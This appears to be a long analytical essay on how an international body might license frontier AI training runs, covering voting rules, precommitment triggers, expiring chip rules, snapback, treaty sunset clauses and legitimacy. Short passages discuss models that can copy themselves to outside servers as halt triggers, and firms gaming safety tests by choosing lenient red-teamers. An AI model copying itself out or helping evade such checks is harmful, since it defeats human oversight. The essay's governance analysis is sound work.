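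The agency was worried about momentum, especially in front of a passionate audience. Suppose that safe and dangerous runs are equally common, the two errors are equally bad, and each member is right 80% of the time. If members vote in turn and the first two say yes, the third has good reason to say yes even with a worrying result, because the first two members' evidence outweighs it. Everyone after that has the same reason, so a fifteen-to-nothing vote may reflect only two people's evidence. The first two will both wrongly approve about 4% of dangerous runs, whereas an honest simultaneous majority vote of all fifteen would approve only 0.4%. Adding more members to a vote taken in turn does not help, just as it does not help when members copy a shared evaluation.

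Theory is less clear about voters who think strategically. In some models they vote the same way whatever the order, because they consider only the case in which their vote decides the outcome. But simultaneous voting has almost no drawbacks, so a licensing body should use it even if momentum turns out to be rare.

The FDA also saw a risk that a comment during the vote could change the meaning of the question, so that members would not all be answering the same one. In its guidance, it advises the chair to settle the meaning beforehand and allow no discussion during the vote. The question should not be leading or contain double negatives, and members should receive it with their briefing papers as far as possible. After the vote, members can explain their votes, and the chair may hold a second vote on a reworded question.

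This would matter for AI because "Is the model safe?" could mean safe with the proposed safeguards, safe if stolen, or safer than the models already on sale. A better question would be "Should the body license this run on the attached conditions?"

The FDA rejects secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion, and it puts each member's name and vote on the public record. The case for secrecy is stronger where someone might buy votes, a risk associated with the largest applicants. The FDA's committees also only advise, so a badly run vote does less damage there than in a body whose vote decides whether to grant a licence.

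### The Vogtle dissent

On 9 February 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 4–1 to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first approval of a new nuclear plant since 1978, according to Associated Press (2012). The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against. He wanted a binding commitment that the plant would adopt the safety changes that followed from the Fukushima disaster in Japan eleven months earlier, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. "I cannot support issuing this license as if Fukushima had never happened," he said in a statement quoted in *NRC Approves Vogtle License, Chairman Only Vote for Safety* (Hancock, 2012).

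According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear power*, the other four replied in writing that nobody could yet define such a condition meaningfully, and that the NRC could impose new requirements later without writing them into the licence. Readers can therefore see that the commissioners disagreed about whether to settle a known safety problem before or after granting permission, which the 4–1 result alone would not have shown.

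Under a unanimity rule, Jaczko could have held up the licence until he got his condition. Whether that would have been better depends on how well the NRC could enforce new requirements on a plant already under construction. The argument for adding requirements later is weaker for AI, because a regulator can order changes to a reactor but not to stolen copies of a model. Members should therefore be more willing to insist on conditions before a training run starts.

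The commissioners also reviewed the staff's work rather than judging the reactors from scratch. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2012), they had to decide whether the staff's review was adequate to support the findings that the law requires. The staff had spent more than three years on the application, and a separate advisory committee had also examined it. The commissioners sent written questions, held a two-day hearing with 49 witnesses from the staff and 11 from the company, and then asked more questions.

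An AI body making two decisions a week would have to rely on its staff in much the same way. But if members vote only on whether the staff did a proper job, they can avoid saying how much danger they are willing to accept. The staff should report what the tests found, how likely they think serious harm is, and how uncertain they are. The members should decide whether that risk is acceptable, and a member who rejects a staff finding should say which one and why. The staff's report should not recommend a vote, because that would mix the question of how large the risk is with the question of whether to accept it, and reluctant members could defer to the recommendation instead of defending their own judgment.

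### A majority just to raise an alarm

The EU's AI Act has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). During their term, members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public (Agence Europe, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). The panel can send a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

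The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires an alert to give reasons and to have the votes of at least a simple majority of the panel's members. With all 60 seats filled, that is 31 votes. If 20 members don't take part, an alert still needs 31 votes from the remaining 40, or more than three-quarters of them. The panel can add more specific procedures, but it cannot lower the threshold below a simple majority.

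The European Commission (2025) justifies requiring a majority by citing an alert's possible implications for the provider. This concern is fair, because even a mistaken alert could damage a firm, but the alert itself restricts nothing. A false alarm takes up some of the AI Office's time and causes the firm some trouble, while failing to send a warranted alert could leave a dangerous model in use. The threshold for an alert should therefore be well below the one for a licence. A low threshold also helps when only a few members have the relevant expertise. Under the majority rule, four biologists on the panel who recognise a dangerous ability must persuade 27 colleagues who may know little biology.

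A licensing body could let any three of its fifteen members demand a formal review of a model and publish their reasons, while still requiring ten votes to grant a licence. Members could use this power to waste the staff's time, but the charter could limit how often the same members may use it without new evidence.

### From first reading to published vote

For a large training run, the fifteen members could proceed as follows:

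1. The staff send every member the evaluators' full results, their own findings and the exact question for the vote.
2. Each member writes a separate assessment before any discussion, with an estimate of the danger, the evidence behind it and anything they could not explain. They do not say how they will vote.
3. The secretary circulates all the assessments at once.
4. Members question the staff, the evaluators and the firm, and then discuss the case among themselves.
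5. They vote simultaneously on the licence and its conditions.
6. The body publishes each member's vote and reasons, including dissents, without details that would help somebody misuse the model.

The written assessments serve much of the same purpose as a straw poll without showing anyone how close the vote is. They also record what each member thought before hearing the others. If eleven members were worried on Monday and fourteen vote yes on Thursday, the staff can ask what changed their minds. There may be a good reason, such as a new safeguard.

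Publishing votes and reasons puts pressure on members who vote for their government's interests, because other experts can criticise the reasons they give. It also lets that government check that they followed its instructions. This check probably makes little difference in a body of state representatives, since governments can usually find out how their own officials voted. Publication exposes independent experts more, which strengthens the case for protecting them from dismissal. Publishing reasons also matters for the body's legitimacy, but the body would need the reasons even if no outsider ever questioned it, to find out which of its members judge well.

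A dissent can also make the result more credible. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court whose rule was to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict. If somebody may have captured the whole court, a lone dissent is evidence that the other judges were not all controlled by the same person. The chair of an AI body therefore shouldn't press the last opponent to join the majority just to make the vote look unanimous.

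Only the vote on the licence should count, but members should also record separately whether they think the danger is below some limit and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Holding a binding vote on each of these questions instead could approve a run that most members oppose. If ten of the fifteen members say yes to the first question and ten to the second, as few as five may have said yes to both.

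## Fixing decisions in advance

Refusing a finished model is harder than refusing a proposed one. By the time the fifteen members vote on its release, the developer may have spent billions of dollars on it, customers may be waiting, and the host state may be relying on it to stay ahead of a rival. A member who agreed two years earlier that a model able to copy itself onto other computers should stay switched off may now argue that this one is different, perhaps because the test was unrealistic or the firm has promised a fix by spring. Any one exception may be defensible, but if the body always finds a reason to make one, the limit has no effect.

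A precommitment is a rule that fixes in advance what will follow from a stated event. It is meant to settle the matter before anyone has a finished model to lose. The rule must specify the triggering event, who certifies that it has happened, what consequence follows without a further vote, and how many votes can undo that consequence. For example, a charter might require a developer to switch off a model within 72 hours if two of the body's three evaluation teams find that it can copy itself to outside servers. The developer could switch it back on only if at least twelve of the body's fifteen members voted to allow it.

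Each part can fail separately. If the trigger is vague, people will argue about whether the event has happened. A certifier who loses money by reporting the event will be slow to report it. If the consequence needs another vote, members face the same pressure as before. If ten votes can both license a model and lift a halt, the rule adds little, because the ten members who would have approved the model can waive the halt.

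Suppose seven members think the model is safe, and each of the other eight has a 40% chance of giving way to pressure. If lifting the halt takes ten votes, at least three of the eight must give way, which happens 68% of the time. If it takes twelve, at least five must give way, and the chance falls to 17%. This assumes that pressure works on each member separately. If one government pressures all eight at once, they may give way together, and the higher threshold helps very little.

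A high threshold for lifting a halt also makes a false alarm harder to correct. The evaluators should therefore be able to withdraw their finding if new tests contradict it, which would end the halt without a vote.

### Chip rules that expire

A date is the simplest trigger, since nobody can dispute whether it has passed. Aarne and Petrie use one in their proposal for AI chips that enforce jointly agreed rules. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the "approvers", a small group of major states or blocs. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, measured by a clock on the chip. If the approvers could not all agree on a new set, a smaller fraction, such as a majority, could extend the old one. Otherwise the chips would lock, or fall back to a stricter baseline that still allowed small computations.

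Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a period of perhaps one month, so that the approvers can correct software faults quickly, and lengthening it once the software is stable. They would shorten it again if AI began to change too fast for the rules to keep up.

Without an expiry date, a chip's owner could ignore a stricter update. Instead of using expiry dates, the approvers could ask owners to prove which rules their chips are running and threaten to retaliate against anyone whose rules are out of date. But a state could then wait to install an update until the others had, and for a while it would be the only one able to break the new rules.

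If renewal needs every signature, expiry lets one approver hold the others hostage by threatening to let all the chips lock unless they give it what it wants. The threat is most dangerous if that approver has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and shut off everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Letting a smaller group extend the old rules weakens this threat but creates another. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules after an alarming test. If any one of them can extend the old rules alone, it can do so in secret and keep some of its data centres under them, and nothing on the chips there would show that stricter rules existed.

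If an extension needs signatures from e of n approvers, then e conspirators can grant one secretly, and n − e + 1 can hold the system hostage by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier.

| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Conspirators for a secret extension | Conspirators to hold the system hostage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
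| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Every voting rule has drawbacks in a small group. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this if the two used their leverage to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of benefits.

They also suggest technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which rules they were running, but a state could hide some chips and claim they were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a secure device that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting versions. The detailed design of such a device is still an open question.

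A licensing body could largely prevent secret extensions by publishing every renewal, but a minority of members could still threaten to block renewal to extract concessions. If renewing a licence takes ten votes, six members can threaten to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks depend on. If eight votes can extend the old licence for one more term, that threat takes eight members. The charter should limit such extensions, perhaps to two. Otherwise, eight members could keep a model in use indefinitely without the ten votes needed for renewal. If the extension also failed, existing users could keep the model but the firm could not add new ones, as under the intermediate default suggested earlier.

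Aarne and Petrie also consider a "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser. This is easy to build because owners who can refuse updates will accept only those that give them more freedom. It protects owners from abusive new demands, but it also stops the approvers from starting with light rules and tightening them when evidence of danger appears. A licensing body could offer firms a more limited protection by promising not to tighten a licence's conditions before renewal unless a trigger in the charter required it.

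### How long an unsafe licence would last

Suppose new evidence shows that a licensed model is unsafe, but the body can do nothing until the licence comes up for renewal. If the evidence is equally likely to appear at any point in the term, the model stays in use for another half a term on average. That is about six weeks with quarterly renewal and six months with annual renewal. In the worst case, the model stays in use for the whole term.

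This assumes that the body always recognises the evidence at the next renewal. If it does so only with probability p, and the term is T, the average exposure is:

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

The second part is the extra time from renewals at which the body misses the danger.

| Renewal | Danger always recognised | Recognised 80% of the time | Recognised 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 1.5 months | 2.25 months | 4.5 months |
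| Every year | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |

Frequent renewals are useful only if members have time to do them properly. If 100 of the more than 200 large models projected for 2030 were still in use, quarterly renewals would add 400 decisions a year to the 113 on new runs and deployments. Members would face about ten decisions a week and would probably approve most of them without proper review. If they then recognised only 20% of dangers, the average exposure would be 13.5 months, longer than with an annual review that recognised 80%.

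The body could renew licences for the ten most capable models every quarter and for the other 90 once a year. This would mean 130 renewals a year and bring the total caseload to just under five decisions a week. Triggers and emergency powers could deal with urgent dangers between renewals. None of these measures would help with stolen copies, which would keep working after the licence expired.

### How snapback reversed the veto on Iran

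Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto an ordinary Security Council resolution to restore the sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the sanctions would instead return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of "significant non-performance", unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

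France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this "snapback" process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief, which needed nine votes in favour to pass (Mishra, 2025). Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine countries voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had pressed South Korea to hold the vote, although they opposed the resolution, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025).

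A week later Russia and China proposed extending the relief by six months to give talks more time. The proposal failed by the same four votes to nine, with the same two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

The reversal almost certainly decided the outcome. Nine countries opposed continued relief, just enough to pass an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. Under snapback, their votes could not stop the sanctions from returning.

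The process was weaker on certification, because the party accusing Iran also certified the breach. Britain's representative told the Council that a party that believed Iran was in significant breach could start snapback with a notification alone. France did cite reports by international inspectors that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal. But Russia called the three European countries "chronic violators" of the deal and denied that they had any legal grounds to act.

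After the second vote, Russia's representative said that "there will be no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to restore the sanctions "null and void". Sanctions can return without a vote, but governments still have to enforce them, and a dispute over whether they were validly triggered gives governments a reason not to. An independent certifier would have made Russia and Iran's objection less convincing to others, even if it might not have persuaded either country.

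The Europeans also faced a deadline, because the resolution, and with it snapback, was due to expire on 18 October. Britain said that they had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but that Iran had not done so. A power that expires gives its holders a reason to use it before the deadline, even if they would prefer to wait, so in an AI charter the power to challenge a licence should last as long as the licence does.

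A drafter who borrows the Council's reversed question should leave out its veto. France alone could have started snapback and then vetoed any attempt to stop it. The same arrangement in an AI body would let a single member end any licence. Instead, three members could start a 30-day period by citing a finding from the evaluators, and the licence would lapse at the end of it unless ten members voted to keep it. This procedure would suit dangers that leave time for debate, and the 72-hour rule would still cover urgent ones.

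### MacAskill's convention

In a rough note published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a precommitment for the start of an "intelligence explosion", by which he means a period in which AI speeds up technological progress as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A panel of leading experts would decide when it had begun, helped by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators.

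The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel announced that the threshold had been crossed. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and other matters. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and avoided aggressive acts such as stealing models. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

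He wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover and before one country has far more power than the rest. But he also wants it to come late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI to help with the negotiations. A formal announcement would turn a gradual process into a single event, which he thinks would make it easier for governments to act.

The United States could pause for a month and keep most of its lead if it were much more than a month ahead. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts its lead over China at around seven months, so the pause would use up about a seventh of it. MacAskill admits that his plan would not work if progress became explosive within days or weeks, and that rivals would have an extra month to steal models. He thinks rivals would gain more by joining the convention.

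The plan is weakest on what happens if the United States changes its mind. MacAskill suggests that machine learning researchers could agree to stop work after the threshold unless the government kept its promise. This might put some pressure on a president, but it would take a great many researchers, and those who disagreed could keep working. The pause also ends by default, so a country that wanted to resume development could wait out the month without agreeing to anything.

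A reader of the note also worried that the panel might announce an explosion too early because AI had passed a benchmark, or that everybody might wait for a threshold that never came while gradual dangers built up. The same reader suspected that some countries would promise a lot because they expected never to have to deliver. That is a fair worry about any distant trigger, and a good reason to combine one with an expiry date.

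### Finke's five-year limit

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have already agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and asks how that restriction should end. He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets particular criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly say how an individual country can leave.

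He judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four standards. He ranks accuracy first, meaning how well a condition reflects whether the danger has fallen. Sovereignty is second, meaning how much freedom the condition leaves to each state. Verifiability is third, meaning how clearly everyone can see that the condition has been met. Precedent is last, meaning whether earlier treaties offer a successful example.

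| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
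| A later body sets the conditions | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. Progress in preparedness, which includes better safety research and a society better able to cope with AI, is the only condition he rates high for accuracy. But he doubts that anyone can yet specify how much progress is enough.

He therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not accepted any conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

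Leaving the conditions to an expert council would be simpler, but Finke expects governments to resist it. One government may worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, while the council may weigh these dangers differently from either. The governments as a group may also be more or less cautious than the council. States that foresee such disagreements may refuse to join. Finke also thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Such disagreement is also a problem for the 2025 superintelligence statement, which makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting its proposed ban.

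The council could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that a system obeys certain safety rules, or whether they can explain all of its outputs through features that people can understand. Experts would agree on these questions more easily, but Finke does not think any one of them would be enough.

His proposal has a weak default. If the parties agree on nothing, the cap ends after five years, so a state that wants to race only has to reject both the proposed conditions and the extension. He suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of the parties might be enough to move to the next phase. A stronger rule would continue the cap for two years unless a supermajority voted to end it. Some states would then refuse to sign, but those that signed would have a reason to negotiate seriously before the deadline.

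Finke justifies the four months' notice with a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. He reports that about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

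Four months' notice is too short when the state that wants to leave already has the chips, because it could prepare a large run while still a member and start it as soon as the notice expired. The charter could allow four months' notice if independent inspectors confirmed that an outsider was catching up, and require a year in every other case. This rule would also reduce disputes over what counts as an extraordinary event. North Korea said in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

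### How Anthropic's pause pledge gave way

Anthropic controlled every part of its advance commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company itself tested whether a model had reached a level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as stating that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and on 24 February 2026 it did so, dropping the pause commitment.

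Amodei and Anthropic's board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which quotes a report in TIME. No one outside the company had a vote. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which describes the highest of RAND's security levels as "currently not possible".

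Karnofsky (2026) gives a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he led the rewrite and is defending his own work. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its development, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

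Two changes came when the old rules were about to become burdensome. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, though Anthropic (2026) noted on its policy page that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one. Neither change proves bad faith, but an outside certifier could not have changed the standard so easily.

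The pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Yet one reader, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

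The new policy requires a public report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, and a published list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also point out that the change gave up a credible warning to governments, because a pause would have drawn much more attention than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and still defends releasing the model.

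Anthropic can still choose to pause, and Amodei's delay of at least six weeks in November shows that it sometimes will, but the company decided when to delay and for how long. Other developers' frameworks probably contain no stronger commitments to pause. Williams and Freund report that eleven companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Karnofsky does not believe that such a framework would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own.

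Licensing would remove much of the competitive problem, because the same halt would apply to every applicant, though not to developers outside the body's reach. Members would still have to interpret ambiguous tests, and whoever certified whether a model had reached a threshold would still face pressure to say it had not.

### When triggers age or firms game them

Anthropic's experience also supports the more general objection that fixed triggers soon become outdated. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years. The company's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial might help, but by the time one is finished, the company has a more powerful model.

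A limit on computing power becomes less strict over time, because developers keep finding better methods and data that let a training run of a fixed size produce a more capable model each year. If these improvements doubled the value of each operation every year, a run at Finke's cap would achieve as much after five years as a run 32 times larger would today. The unchanged cap would then allow much more dangerous models.

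Firms can also meet the wording of a trigger without reducing the danger. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but in a similar challenge open to the public, several people did so within five days. A firm that could choose its own testers might therefore get an unsafe model through the test.

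If the cap could rise only after a period without serious incidents, opponents of AI could also cheat, by causing an incident to keep the cap in place. A database that Finke cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A condition of no incidents at all might never be met, and a looser one would lead to arguments about which incidents counted.

These problems are a reason to keep the consequence fixed but let the tests change. The body's evaluators could replace outdated tests every few months and keep the new ones secret until they use them. Raising the capability level that triggers a halt should be harder. A higher level could require twelve votes and apply only to models whose training has not yet begun, so that members could not use it to exempt a finished model from a halt. Lowering the level could require only eight votes.

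Some triggers should also take effect when a developer can't make a good enough case that the risk is low, even without proof that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer make such a case. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A trigger that required such evidence would not have taken effect in that time.

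The drawback is more false alarms, so the consequence should depend on the strength of the finding. Suppose that three independent evaluation teams are each right 80% of the time, as before. If one team's alarm is enough to activate the trigger, it catches 99% of dangerous models but also 49% of safe ones. If two teams must agree, it catches 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One team's alarm could therefore stop the firm from adding new customers, and a second could require it to switch the model off.

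MacAskill's panel avoids some of the gaming by treating benchmarks only as guidelines, since a firm cannot train a model to pass a test based on expert judgement. But a government can pressure experts more easily than it can change a test result. The written test is the better trigger for a danger that evaluators can measure fairly well, such as a model copying itself. The panel is better for a broad change such as an intelligence explosion, provided its members have fixed terms and publish their reasons.

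Neither approach works for a danger that nobody has thought of. An expiry date still gives some protection, because the firm must apply for a new licence even if no trigger has fired, and the members can then consider what they have learned since granting the old one.

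## What makes a majority decision legitimate

Suppose the body votes ten to five to license an American training run, and Brazil, one of the five, must now live with a danger it voted against. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes normative legitimacy, which here is whether the body had the right to decide this for Brazil, from sociological legitimacy, which is whether Brazilians believe it had that right.

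A licensing body needs both kinds of legitimacy, the right to decide and people's belief that it has that right. Neither guarantees the other, because people may trust a body that hides its mistakes and distrust one that decides well. A body without the right to decide has no good answer to Brazil's complaint. If people don't believe it has that right, governments will come under pressure at home to ignore its decisions, and the body depends on those governments for enforcement.

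Buchanan and Keohane hold that members of a legitimate institution have a reason to comply even with decisions they think are wrong. Similarly, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has a reason to follow even those that seem pointless. If a member such as Brazil complies only when it agrees with the result, it is treating the institution's decisions as advice.

Removing the veto makes both kinds of legitimacy harder to achieve. If Brazil had a veto, it would have agreed to every licence the body granted. Under a ten-vote rule it has agreed only to the charter, so opposition politicians can say that foreigners imposed this run on the country.

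But a veto doesn't secure everyone's consent either. If one member alone stops a run, the other fourteen have to accept a refusal they voted against, so they have the same complaint that Brazil has under the ten-vote rule.

Governments seem increasingly to prefer consensus. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. An AI body whose members could outvote one another would go against this trend.

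### What a state agrees to when it joins

Buchanan and Keohane don't think a government's consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so their consent cannot give an institution a legitimacy that they lack themselves. On this view, it isn't enough to answer Brazil by pointing out that it signed the charter, including the voting rule.

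Even a democracy's consent counts for less if it had no real choice. Weak countries can hardly stay out of the WTO, for example, because they would lose too much. An AI body would have the same problem if its members denied advanced chips or models to everyone else. Such penalties may be necessary to make countries join, but the harsher they are, the weaker the evidence that a country that signed did so freely.

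Consent also weakens as it passes from voters to officials. Brazilians elect a government, which appoints a representative, who votes on a report that evaluators wrote. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the public's influence can become nominal over such a chain.

They also reject the opposite view, that an institution needs every state's consent, because requiring it would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They think weak states generally have more to fear when powerful states act outside institutions than when powerful states dominate inside them. The argument applies well to AI, because without the licensing body the American developer would have approved its own run and Brazil would have had no vote.

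As a compromise, Buchanan and Keohane propose a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. One democracy's dissent doesn't settle the matter. Continued consent is important for AI because a government that signs a charter in 2027 cannot know what models will be able to do in 2032. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty.

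China is the hard case because a body without it would leave some of the largest training runs unregulated. That is a good reason to give China a seat, but on this view nobody could defend a licence on the grounds that China had agreed to it.

### Four tests for a licence

Buchanan and Keohane propose three substantive tests of an institution's legitimacy, and say it should be open enough for outsiders to check whether it passes. In their view, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more tests it passes and the better it does on each.

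Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights. These include physical security, freedom from slavery and forced labour, and subsistence. Some risk from a run does not by itself make a licence unjust. If it did, licensing any nuclear reactor would be unjust. But the body would fail this test if it kept renewing the licence of a system that a government was using to hunt down dissidents. The charter should forbid such a licence however many members vote for it. The test is much less helpful for deciding what chance of mass death is acceptable, which members will mostly disagree about.

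Comparative benefit means that the institution must provide a benefit people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would do much better. For AI, the alternative is that developers keep approving their own runs. With the earlier caseload of 57 new runs a year, a tenth of them dangerous, about 1.1 dangerous runs would go ahead each year if developers wrongly approved 20% of their own dangerous runs, the same error rate as a single member in the earlier examples. A body with a 2% error rate, the figure for a ten-vote rule when members sometimes copy the same evaluation, would cut this to about 0.11.

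If a fifth of all runs moved to countries outside the body, the number of dangerous runs would rise to about 0.32 a year. That is still less than a third of the number without a body, but about 70% of them would come from outside. Persuading more states to join would therefore do more good than raising the voting threshold, and it might justify a concession on voting rules that looks bad on its own.

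Institutional integrity means that an institution's conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's main example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the most damning charge was that UN oversight bodies had not followed their own procedures. The IMF failed more subtly in the 1990s, when it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

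An AI body could easily repeat the IMF's mistake, for example by insisting on strict security at a small country's laboratory but accepting a promise from an American one. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the licence conditions set for similar models and how often the body enforced them. One lenient decision proves little, but a pattern of greater leniency towards laboratories in more powerful states would be serious.

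Openness lets outsiders judge whether an institution meets the other conditions for legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their more consequential decisions publicly and respond to criticism. People who are not among an institution's official overseers must be able to argue that they should be. Accountability to existing overseers alone is not enough, as with the World Bank, which has long answered to its biggest donors.

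Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need. They compare such an institution to a seller who won't let a mechanic examine a used car. They also expect independent groups to collect scattered evidence, so that officials never know when somebody will put it together. This kind of monitoring works better for human rights or pollution than for AI, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or visit a data centre uninvited. The charter would therefore have to give some independent researchers access to the models and the evaluators' results, with limits on publishing anything that would help somebody misuse a model.

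Buchanan and Keohane would sometimes excuse an institution that fails one or two tests, but only if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without the institution would be grim enough, and the institution has the resources and political will to correct the failing. Supporters of almost any AI body could claim that things would be grim without it, so a reviewer should ask for a plan with dates for fixing the failing, and check at the next review whether the body carried it out.

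### People outside the member states

If the fifteen members license a dangerous run, people in countries with no seat bear some of the risk of a catastrophe, probably with little of the profit. They also have no vote, whereas Brazil at least had one. Buchanan and Keohane point out that even well-functioning democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners, so the consent of democratic members doesn't answer these outsiders' complaint.

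Giving every country an equal vote would not fully settle whether a majority decision is legitimate. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) argues that, on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view of democracy, a law is illegitimate if voters have equal votes but unequal stakes. For AI, the stakes depend on the danger. Everyone has about the same amount to lose from human extinction, but a model that puts call-centre workers out of a job matters far more to the Philippines than to Norway.

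The usual reply is that a body that includes everyone will never decide anything. Buchanan and Keohane argue more carefully that global democracy is not available because there is no worldwide political community, and many of the states that would have to represent people are themselves undemocratic. A licensing body would also have to consult nearly 200 governments about two decisions a week.

Although this is a good argument against giving everybody a veto, it is a weak reason to deny outsiders a say. The body could accept written evidence from non-member governments and the public for 14 days before it voted on a large run, and it would have to answer the main objections in its published reasons. It could also reserve three of the fifteen seats for people from non-member countries. Under a ten-vote rule, those three could block a run only if at least three others also opposed it. If the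 members chose the three, they could pick friends, so it would be better to select them by lot from a list that non-members drew up.

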